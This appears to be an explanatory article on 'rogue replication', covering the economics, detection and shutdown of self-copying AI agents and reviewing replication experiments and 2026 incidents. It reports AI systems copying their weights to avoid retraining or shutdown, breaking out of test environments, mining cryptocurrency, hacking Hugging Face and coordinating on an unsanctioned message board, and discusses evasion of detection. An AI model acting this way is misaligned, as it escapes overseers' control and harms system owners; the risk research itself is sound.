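# Rogue replication: could AI agents sustain and multiply themselves outside human control?

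## What is rogue replication, and where did the idea come from?

Rogue replication is a scenario in which AI agents that no person or organisation controls acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the scenario under this name in a 2024 post. This account of the post relies on other authors' descriptions. Citing 2024 work by METR, Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that other dangerous abilities make existing risks worse, whereas autonomous replication would let AI systems operate entirely beyond human control and oversight.

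The AI agents discussed here have two parts, a language model and the software around it, called the harness or scaffolding. The model produces text, including text that describes the next action to take. The harness carries out the action with tools such as a command line or a web browser, then feeds the result back to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends. The model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute (processors, mainly graphics processors or GPUs) can run it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface to which other programs send requests. Where the weights are stored matters because an agent that depends on its developer's servers stops when the developer cuts it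 off.

### The chain of events

The scenario starts with a capable model running where nobody directs it. A developer might publish the weights, a thief might steal them, or the model might copy its own weights out of the developer's systems, which is called self-exfiltration. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a more mundane route, in which an organisation deploys an agent for some task and later believes it has decommissioned every instance, while copies keep running as a "shadow population" that nobody oversees.

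The agent then needs money and compute. Large models cost money for every hour they run, so an agent without an owner has to earn money, through freelance work or crime, and use it to rent processors. It would face identity checks under the "know your customer" (KYC) rules that banks and cloud providers use to verify who is paying. It could also break into other people's machines and use them without paying. At this point, the scenario assumes that the agent could cover its costs in some such way.

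Copying comes next, and it involves more than duplicating a file. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, break it into four milestones:

- gaining access to the target machine and finding out which software it lacks;
- transferring the agent's code and the model's weights;
- installing the model and starting it as a running service;
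- starting the agent program that sends requests to the model.

They count the result as a replica only if it runs separately from the original, keeps running after the original stops and has the same functions. The last condition matters most for the scenario because a replica with the same functions can itself replicate, so the number of agents can keep doubling. Installing an unrelated model on a server doesn't lead to this growth. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a similar definition, which requires a complete working replica on other machines, made without human supervision.

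People will presumably try to stop the agents, so the agents also have to survive. A hosting company can delete a single agent on a rented server, but a population spread over many hosts and countries is harder to deal with. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes the problem as the lack of any "single off switch", and Reid and colleagues attribute it to the open internet having no authority that could enforce a shutdown everywhere.

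The last step is scale. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) ask what a system might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend their income on more copies, faster computation, better harnesses, or fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's weights), and might eventually train more capable successors. They might get better at something catastrophic, such as designing biological weapons. But Kinniment and colleagues also point out that crude methods, such as ransomware, blackmail, manipulation, and paying people to commit crimes, would do a lot of damage at this scale.

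Grey and Segerie add an evolutionary argument. Copies that hide better, earn more or resist interference will displace the ones that don't, and over time the population will consist of agents suited to survival and spread, whatever their makers intended. Selection can't act on identical copies, so the argument applies only to agents that alter themselves or their harness and pass the changes on.

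Every step has to succeed, and if any one fails, the problem is smaller. A stolen model that can't pay for compute stops running when the money runs out. An agent that covers its costs but never copies itself is a nuisance, but only a single program. Even a population that grows for a while may be too small, or spend too much effort avoiding detection, to do much harm.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

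Before the term "rogue replication" was in use, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed in 2023 a set of abilities it called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Kinniment and colleagues define a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things without human help: make money; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

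A system can meet the ARA threshold without being able to escape by stealing its own weights. The definition leaves out this ability so that the threshold stays informative if someone else has already leaked or stolen the weights. A thief could also fine-tune the model and push its abilities towards their limit.

The researchers built four agents to see how far current systems were from the threshold. Two ran on the GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March 2023, one on a pre-release version of GPT-4, and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The simplest could only run commands and write down its reasoning. The others could also hand subtasks to new instances of themselves and use a text-based browser. Each agent attempted 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs, and a human graded each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. In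 others, the agent had to make a phone call through an online service, create a Bitcoin wallet, install an open model on a rented server, or write a script that would restart the agent whenever it stopped. The hardest tasks were to fine-tune a model to handle longer texts and to obtain a consenting student's university password with a phishing email.

The researchers wanted to measure capability (whether a system can do something if it tries), not propensity (whether it tries). One agent's standing instructions set its ultimate goal as gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible. When a model refused a step, an overseer rewrote the refusal as a statement of willingness and let the run continue. The phishing run shown in detail needed ten such changes, about 6% of its actions. Overseers also checked any action that would affect the outside world, and faked the result when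 the real action would have been unsafe.

The agents did badly, completing only 9 of 48 runs. All four found the password, two made the phone call, two found an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the day's most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

The way the agents failed is more informative than the tally. In the phishing run, which took more than a hundred actions, the agent left out the student's university when it delegated the research, so it collected facts about someone else with the same name. It then built an unconvincing fake login page from a written summary of the real one, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element of a web-hosting site. Another agent made a fairly basic error, given that the ability being tested is supposed to include self-preservation. While working on the restart script, it guessed the wrong location for its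 own program and then issued a command that would have killed that program if it had been running on the same machine.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks easier than ARA itself, so an agent capable of ARA should pass most or all of them. Failure is therefore strong evidence that an agent is not capable of ARA, while success would have shown only that harder tests were needed. The researchers concluded that their four agents were far from capable of ARA, and that casual users of the same models, without access to fine-tuning, were very unlikely to get close.

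They declined to extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, because better harnesses, fine-tuning or larger models could each change the result. They had a little evidence that fine-tuning might help. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version, although nobody had trained it for replication. They offered this only as a possible example, and one run per task is thin support for the comparison. Their caution was still sensible, because tests on newer models have since produced very different results.

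### A benchmark or a threat model

A benchmark here is a concrete ability that evaluators can measure and that roughly tracks danger. A threat model is an account of who or what causes harm, by which steps, and why nobody stops it. The 2023 paper contains some of each, but it mostly uses ARA as a benchmark, a threshold above which it is much harder to put bounds on what a model could do. Below the threshold, a developer can reason about a known number of copies running on known machines. This reasoning no longer works above it, because the copies might be anywhere and might have had years to work.

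A benchmark like this can be useful even if no agent ever replicates in the wild. The abilities to earn money, set up servers and recover from mistakes would also matter in other dangerous situations, such as large-scale fraud directed by humans.

Treating ARA as a threat model rather than a benchmark means asking whether an agent would try to replicate, who would release it, and whether its income would exceed its costs once competitors and police had noticed it. The objection that cloud companies would catch such an agent within a week could be decisive against the threat model, but it matters little for a benchmark, because the agent would still have the ability. Test results are also weaker evidence for a threat model, since showing that a model can copy itself between two machines it already has access to tests only one of the steps involved.

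Later authors have mostly taken the second reading, though they disagree about the scenario. Pan and colleagues say that the leading companies' threat models place self-replication at the highest risk level, and they list ARA as Anthropic's version of it. Grey and Segerie call autonomous replication an existential risk, because monitoring a model's API traffic or shutting down servers would no longer work against it. Reid and colleagues describe a more modest problem. They classify rogue replication as a failure of authorisation in managing an agent's life cycle, in which stray copies consume resources and take actions that others can still trace to the organisation that first deployed them. Evidence for this modest version does little to establish the existential one.

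### Four things that are not rogue replication

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and a criminal could build one around a language model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats the deliberate release of self-replicating agents by people as one threat model and replication on an agent's own initiative as another. The two require largely the same technical abilities, but they differ in control, because a criminal chooses the worm's purpose and has every reason to keep a way of steering it. Rogue replication also faces extra barriers. The most obvious is propensity, because a rogue agent would have to start copying itself without being told to, while a worm is built to do so. A criminal's worm would become a case of rogue replication if its maker went to prison and it went on funding and copying itself.

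**Self-exfiltration alone.** Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* defines self-exfiltration as an AI stealing its weights and running them on an external server. (Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they work against their developers.) Rogue replication could start this way, but it could also start with people publishing or stealing the weights. A model that has reached one outside server still has to pay for that server and obtain others.

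In a **rogue internal deployment**, AI agents run without authorisation on the developer's own computers. Buck Shlegeris distinguished this in 2024, in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from models running on outside hardware after someone or something has taken their weights. Internal agents need no income and face no identity checks, because they use compute the developer has already paid for. The developer can switch off the machines if it finds out, because it owns them.

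In *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), the pseudonymous author eggsyntax considers agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. Everything that distinguishes one such agent from another is held in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The model runs on its provider's servers and doesn't need to be copied. To replicate, the agent rents or borrows a small server, installs the harness, copies the text files across and starts the program. In the harmless version, a user asks her agent to do this, and it does so overnight using her account details.

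The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about a terabyte. That is roughly a million times the size of the agent's files and history, generously assuming those take up one megabyte. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text files would take about a second to upload and the weights more than nine days.

An agent that copies itself without its model's weights still depends on whoever hosts the model. Pan and colleagues tested mainly open-weight models because if OpenAI shut down the server behind one of its models, the original agent and its replica would both stop. But eggsyntax notes that such an agent can switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model once those are good enough at long tasks. If it then ran that model on compute it had obtained for itself, it would differ very little from the rogue agents of the main scenario.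 Until then, eggsyntax compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which cost a good deal of money and damage trust but don't threaten civilisation.

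## Could rogue agents pay for themselves, grow and avoid shutdown?

An agent that runs its own model on rented GPUs can keep running only while its earnings cover the rent. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, the agent has to earn an average of at least $1 an hour, including nights and weekends, without anyone finding it work or fixing its mistakes. For the population to grow, agents have to earn more than that, because each new copy costs money to set up and people will be shutting copies down.

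### A simple growth model

The model below is only an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Suppose each running instance earns r dollars an hour, spends c dollars an hour on compute and saves the difference for further copies, each of which costs k dollars to set up. Each hour the population then adds (r − c)/k new instances for every existing one. If defenders shut down a share h of the instances every hour, the population grows only when

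(r − c)/k > h

In words, the average instance has to save the price of one copy before somebody shuts it down.

If an instance earns r = $3 an hour, costs c = $2 an hour to run and needs k = $1,000 to create a copy, it saves $1 an hour and can pay for one after 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Without shutdowns, the population doubles sooner, in about 29 days, because new copies start saving too. If instances last less than about 42 days on average, the population shrinks.

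Changing one input at a time gives very different results:

| Invented case | Surplus per hour (r − c) | Cost of a copy (k) | Doubling time without shutdowns | Average lifetime needed to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $1.00 | $1,000 | 29 days | 42 days |
| Thin margin | $0.10 | $1,000 | 289 days | 417 days |
| Higher income | $3.00 | $1,000 | 10 days | 14 days |
| Cheap copies | $1.00 | $100 | 3 days | 4 days |

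Of the inputs, only c has good data behind it. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the price of one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU that can run a 27-billion-parameter model, at $1–2 an hour. A 122-billion-parameter model needs two of the newer H100s, which together cost $5–8 an hour. The larger model would presumably earn more, but it would have to bring in $120–192 a day before it could save anything.

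The value of k is much harder to guess. Copying took Palisade's agents 30 to 60 minutes, so the computing time costs a few dollars at most. Nearly all of k would come from getting another machine, including failed attempts. There seem to be no public measurements of k or r for an agent working unsupervised on the open internet.

The model also treats r and h as fixed. Agents in a large population would compete with each other for work and give defenders more practice at finding them, so growth would slow at some point. The model also assumes that every agent has its own GPU. Several agents could share one running copy of an AI model, which would lower c for each of them, but a single shutdown would then stop them all.

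### Competition for the same work

The main economic objection is that human-run agents would take the profit first. A model will be able to run most of a business under a person's supervision before it can run one alone, and that person can register a company, open a bank account and rent processors in bulk. If the work pays, the company will run more agents and other companies will copy it. They will keep expanding until the price of the work falls to the cost of compute, or until their demand for GPUs raises the cost of compute to that price. Either way, r ends up close to c. Rogue agents selling the same work would have nothing left to pay for copies, so their population would shrink at any shutdown rate above zero.

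The rogue agent would also be at a disadvantage to its competitors. It would have to spend some time staying hidden, couldn't sue clients who didn't pay, and would run its model without a large provider's economies of scale.

This objection seems right about the long run but incomplete. Legitimate companies pay for salaries, taxes and investors' returns as well as compute, and competition pushes prices down to the total of these costs. An agent that pays only for compute might still keep a margin at a price where a company makes no profit. Competition also takes time. A new model might make some kind of work profitable several months before the market is crowded, and in the starting example, four months without shutdowns allow about four doublings. Ten agents would become roughly 170, which would not be a crisis, but 10,000 would become roughly 170,000.

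The objection still partly applies to illegal income. Legal companies don't push down the returns from fraud or extortion, but human criminals compete for the same victims and can run the same open-weight models. Crime raises r, but it also raises h, because it gives banks, police and victims a reason to look for the agent. In the table, an income high enough to triple the surplus cuts the time needed to pay for a copy from 42 days to 14. Crime that tripled the surplus would therefore help growth unless it led defenders to find the agent more than three times as fast. An agent that needs only a few dollars an hour might steal too little to attract much attention. Tens of thousands of agents stealing at that rate would take millions of dollars a day, which would give police much more reason to investigate.

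### Renting processors or taking them

Rented hardware is dependable, but an agent has to get past identity checks to use it, and the provider can still inspect the machine, copy its contents or switch it off. An unpaid bill or a complaint about abuse may be reason enough, even if nobody suspects that the customer is an AI. Checks vary between providers, which lose revenue when they turn customers away, and an agent needs only a few lax providers to begin with. It would need many more, or much larger accounts, to grow into a population of thousands.

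An agent that takes over other people's machines pays no rent, so its growth no longer depends on money. The population then grows only if each instance captures, on average, more than one new machine before it loses its own.

Few machines are suitable, because the target needs a GPU with enough memory to run the model and disk space for the weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes for the larger of the two models above. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes the share of internet-facing servers with such GPUs as still small. In its experiments, the agent did not have to search for a target because the researchers named one in its instructions. They had also built the target with a single weakness and no defences. They think finding machines that are equipped, reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

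The bottleneck may loosen, since capable models are getting smaller and people are installing more GPUs. The smaller models in those experiments are already within the size that the research organisation Epoch AI considers feasible for a high-end consumer graphics card. Home computers could therefore become hosts, although their owners turn them off and may notice if they slow down. An agent that switches to a smaller model so that it can run on more machines also becomes less able to earn money or break into other machines. GPU servers are expensive, so their owners have more reason to monitor their use than the owner of a forgotten office computer does.

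Renting machines looks like an easier way for rogue agents to start than hijacking them, at least with current hardware. Both get harder as the number of agents grows, because agents that rent become a noticeable group of unusual customers and agents that hijack use up the most poorly defended machines first.

### Finding the agents and shutting them down

It is fairly plausible that nobody could eradicate a dispersed population of agents. Hosting companies respond to complaints at very different speeds, and if defenders delete 99% of the copies, the rest can start growing again. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes that a hostile system might also leave dormant clones on scattered devices, and that these could restart once people relax their emergency measures. If the model is open-weight, someone could download it and release it again even after every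 rogue copy had been deleted.

But defenders can keep the population small without eradicating it, as long as they keep h above (r − c)/k. A copy that survives by lying dormant earns nothing and makes no copies during that time. The outcome could resemble ordinary malware, which people suppress but never fully eliminate.

How high defenders can push h depends on how visible the agents are. Replication involves large file transfers, unusual GPU use, newly started model servers and, for agents that break into machines, network scanning. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists these signals but also explains why their use is limited. Companies that work with AI move large models and start GPU servers all the time, and the agents in the experiments set up their copies in different ways. A copy also takes under an hour to make, whereas the median company takes 10 days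 to detect an intrusion.

The 10-day figure describes ordinary intrusions, but it gives a sense of scale. If defenders removed half of the remaining instances every 10 days, an instance would last about 14 days on average. In the starting example, the population would then halve roughly every 15 days, but with copies at $100 each, it would double roughly every four days. Whether people could shut the agents down therefore depends heavily on what a copy costs, which nobody knows. An agent that pays its rent and harms nobody isn't an intruder, so it might last much longer than 14 days.

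AI companies are building emergency shutdown mechanisms. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A switch in a developer's data centre wouldn't reach an open-weight model running on someone else's hardware.

Gruetzemacher proposes that governments prepare increasingly severe measures against AI systems that deliberately resist control, for use in incidents that could become catastrophic. The mildest are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Stronger measures include shutting down networks and denying the AI access to compute. The most severe is shutting down power and industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from removing it later,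 and warns that lifting containment too early restores the original problem. The framework deliberately leaves out detection, which is probably the hardest part while the population of rogue agents is still small.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report for the American policy research institute RAND, examines three last resorts. Vermeer chose options that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

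One is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, the pulse could wreck the power grid that people depend on, and other nuclear states might mistake the operation for a first strike.

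Another option is to shut down the internet, but it has no central switch. Its networks connect at more than 1,500 exchange points, and there are more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. The United States would have a better chance of disabling the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that operate its root servers have their headquarters there. But stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the system. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to hunt down the copies without using the internet.

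The last option is to release software that competes with the rogue AI for processors, or another AI that finds and deletes it. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more promising, though highly speculative. The second AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to find compute on scattered devices and get past their defences. However, an AI independent enough to defeat the rogue one might itself escape control.

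He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so it is important to plan with other countries and to prevent the crisis. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also want developers and governments to build security in from the start.

Vermeer's conclusion supports the claim that rogue agents would be unstoppable less strongly than it might appear. He assumed an AI that was already spreading worldwide and posed an imminent catastrophic threat, and he set aside local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. He expects narrower responses to work better when defenders can identify specific targets. A few thousand agents committing petty fraud from rented servers would be much closer to that case than to the one he studied.

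Governments would also have to identify who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack emerged as a key need. A criminal's worm, a foreign state's operation and a population of AI agents that nobody controls could look alike for some time, but only the first two have someone behind them to arrest or deter.

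### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a fictional scenario that puts numbers on the whole process. It modifies AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress, so that agents start replicating in mid-2026. In this version, about 100,000 rogue instances are running in November 2026 and about 1 million by April 2027.

In the story, developers build the first model capable of sustaining itself in early 2026, and someone publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model about six months later. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately release it with instructions to replicate and some cryptocurrency to get started. Governments form teams to hunt the agents but can't remove them all without closing most data centres, so they concentrate on the most harmful ones. In early 2027, a much stronger model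 leaks and replaces most of the existing agents. Governments then impose strict identity checks on cloud customers. Providers resist the checks because the agents are profitable customers, and many agents get round them.

By November, 70% of the instances are trying to earn money and 20% are waging cyberwarfare. Another 7% have miscellaneous goals, some of them benevolent, and 3% are destructive. Most of the money-earners pay part of their income to the people who released them, and the cyberwarfare agents start out with state resources. Ånestrand counts them all as rogue because nobody can control them any longer, even if they still follow their original instructions. His definition matters for the economic argument because most of the agents it covers didn't have to find their own starting money, and some have a sponsor who could presumably release more.

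The later growth would be hard to achieve. A rise from 100,000 to 1 million in five months means doubling about every 45 days, net of shutdowns. With the starting example's inputs, instances would have to survive for nearly four months on average while governments were looking for them.

There would probably be enough chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI compute will reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027, and its growth rate implies 50–60 million that April. A million instances with two H100s each would use about 4% of the April total. Paying for them would be harder, because they would cost $44–70 billion a year at the rental prices above. The leaked model in the story is also very large and might need more than two chips per instance. Sharing or stealing hardware would reduce the bill. Ånestrand thinks the size of such a model limits the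 population to a few million at most. He also expects rogue agents to be a few months behind the best systems, because open-weight models are.

As of early October 2026, no rogue population close to the November figure is known. As recently as May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported what its researchers believed was the first demonstration of a model breaking into a machine and copying its own weights there. The researchers had set up all the machines themselves. A handful of self-funding agents could easily have gone unnoticed since then, but it is much less likely that a population on course for 100,000 has. A population that doubled every 29 days and reached 100,000 in mid-November would already have nearly 40,000 agents, and at $2 an hour each they would be spending almost $2 million a day on compute.

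## What have experiments and incidents shown?

Since the 2023 tests, which the agents mostly failed, researchers have tested most of the technical steps of replication, usually a few at a time and on machines under the researchers' control. Agents have become good at copying a model onto a computer they can already access. There is much less evidence that they can support themselves financially or survive for weeks while people are trying to remove them.

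### Testing the skills separately

Black, Stickland and colleagues built a set of tests called RepliBench at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, and published it in April 2025. RepliBench divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a system, setting up replicas on new compute, and staying there for a long time. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families. In one task, Recursive Replication, an agent must deploy a copy of itself on another machine in a network, and the copy must then do the same.

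The Institute, or UK AISI, tested seven models and published detailed results for the best five. They did well at obtaining compute, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to set up replicas, keep access to the machines and get past identity checks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, measured by pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten tries.

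Pass@10 is a generous measure. If the tries are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This is reasonable for a task like installing software, which an agent can easily retry, but less so for an identity check, because a provider that rejects a suspicious customer may not allow nine more applications.

High scores on individual stages also don't guarantee that an agent can complete the whole process. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all of them only 13% of the time. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

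By December 2025, success rates on the Institute's self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The Institute still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources. Persistence was therefore a weakness in both reports.

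### Copying onto a machine with access provided

Pan and colleagues tested the whole copying process from start to finish. They put 32 models into the same harness and gave each resulting system ten attempts to copy itself to a target it could already access. The tests ran in containers, isolated environments that behave like separate computers. The researchers told each system to make a replica without explaining how, and no human helped.

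Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Success rates rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Some agents dealt with obstacles in ways the researchers hadn't expected, such as killing programs that got in the way. In further tests, at least one attempt succeeded on a target with missing software, a restricted network and too little disk space.

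These results differed greatly from those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported that their own, generally stronger models could do only a few of the necessary subtasks. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies published too little about their harnesses for anyone to reproduce the tests. Pan's results are easier to reconcile with RepliBench, because the agents faced no identity checks and didn't have to keep a replica running for long.

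Each system had ten attempts, so a 10% success rate means one success, and the count of eleven could easily change if the experiment were repeated. An attempt counted as successful once the copied model and agent program were running and answering queries. This is good evidence that the copy worked, but it doesn't establish that the copy could make another one.

### Breaking in first

In Palisade's experiments, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agent had to break into the target before it could copy anything. A run succeeded if the model installed there answered requests. The results for successive Claude and GPT models, leaving out runs in which the model refused, were:

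| Model | Release | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

Refusals greatly reduce some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, which kept its overall success rate to about 15%. But refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone can remove the safety training with fine-tuning.

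Nearly all of Claude's improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and ended up with a working model in two. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in all 35 runs in which it gained control. The rise in the success rate from 6% to 81% therefore mostly reflects better system administration. It is weak evidence about hacking ability, because the targets were easy enough for even Opus 4, the oldest of these Claude models, to break into every time.

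The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed an open-weight model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Palisade used these runs to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do as they catch up.

The Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs (33%), and the one with 122 billion did so in 9 of 47 (19%). The smaller model matched GPT-5.4's success rate, but GPT-5.4 had a harder task. It had to do everything in one session and move a larger set of weights, while Palisade's setup let the Qwen agents hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory.

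Palisade also tested whether a copy could copy itself again. After a single instruction, the 27-billion-parameter model spread from a rented machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy breaking into the next machine. This was one demonstration, so it doesn't establish a success rate. In repeated laboratory runs with the larger model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, although the targets differed.

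At a 6% success rate, a copy running on a hijacked machine would need about 17 attempts on average to capture another, even against targets that were named and undefended, as Palisade's were. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. The agents in Palisade's study also didn't have to earn money or pay for a server.

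### Spreading across household devices

Palisade's targets had data-centre GPUs, which few machines on the internet have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated for Anthropic whether a model could instead spread across cheap household devices. They think small models may be months away from doing this, and that the population could double in a matter of days. That would be slow for a computer worm but much faster than the 29 days in the starting example, because the agents wouldn't pay for their hardware.

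To test whether such devices could run a useful model, the researchers connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At this speed, an agent would need about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens.

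The researchers then tested whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine hardware types. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones when each generation passed its notes to the next. This is a modest form of the adaptation that ARA requires, and it involved no change to the model's weights.

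The replication test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. The researchers had left the devices without password protection, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. No other open-weight model they tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

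GLM-5.2 was far too big for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a different, 8-billion-parameter model on each device. This isn't self-replication by Pan and colleagues' definition, because the installed model lacks GLM-5.2's abilities. Shutting down GLM-5.2's server would also have stopped the spread. The experiment is better evidence that a large model can manage many small ones.

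The forecast depends on small models catching up. Zhou and Freeman report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Each model would still have to spread itself over many boxes, because each has only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory. It would also have to do every step at less than one word per second.

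Even a very large population of AI copies would have little computing power. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that criminals assembled without AI, included more than 2 million machines, mostly TV boxes. A network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but their combined computing power would equal that of at most about 40 H100s, according to Centrum.cz. Renting that much compute would cost $100–160 an hour at the prices above.

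Outside experts disagreed about how much the study adds. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms and networks of hijacked devices for two decades, called the break-in trivial and the "self-replicating" label somewhat misleading, though he expects self-replicating models eventually. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, would have started worrying around the summer of 2027. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

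The critics are right that the demonstration falls well short of what the title claims. The forecast is harder to dismiss because Palisade's results changed so much within a year. But even if a model matched GLM-5.2 on an easy test, the problems of real devices and very slow hardware would remain.

### Whether agents try

In nearly all of these tests, researchers told the agent to replicate. UK AISI had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously as of December 2025, according to Transformer. This is mildly reassuring, though models in tests may have had little reason to copy themselves.

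Some models try to copy themselves when researchers give them a reason to. Pan and colleagues gave a system an unrelated task during which it could discover that people planned to shut it down, and in at least one run it copied itself without being told to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes a stronger result from 2024, when Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

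Palisade also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the models attempted self-replication under operational pressure. The researchers had given the models access to Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Administrators routinely use it to start more copies of an overloaded program, so at least some of these attempts may have had nothing to do with survival.

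An agent could also start acquiring resources without replicating. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Nobody had asked it to do this during training. This is the closest known case of an agent seeking income unprompted, but it mined on processors that someone else paid for, so the case doesn't show that an agent could earn enough to rent its own.

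### Real break-ins during tests

Oliver Sourbut, who co-wrote RepliBench, distinguishes between breaking out, breaking in and full escape. For the incidents of 2026, breaking out means getting past the limits of the test environment, and breaking in means gaining access to someone else's system. Full escape would require an agent to keep running on outside compute after its developer tried to stop it.

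In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

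In August, METR published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

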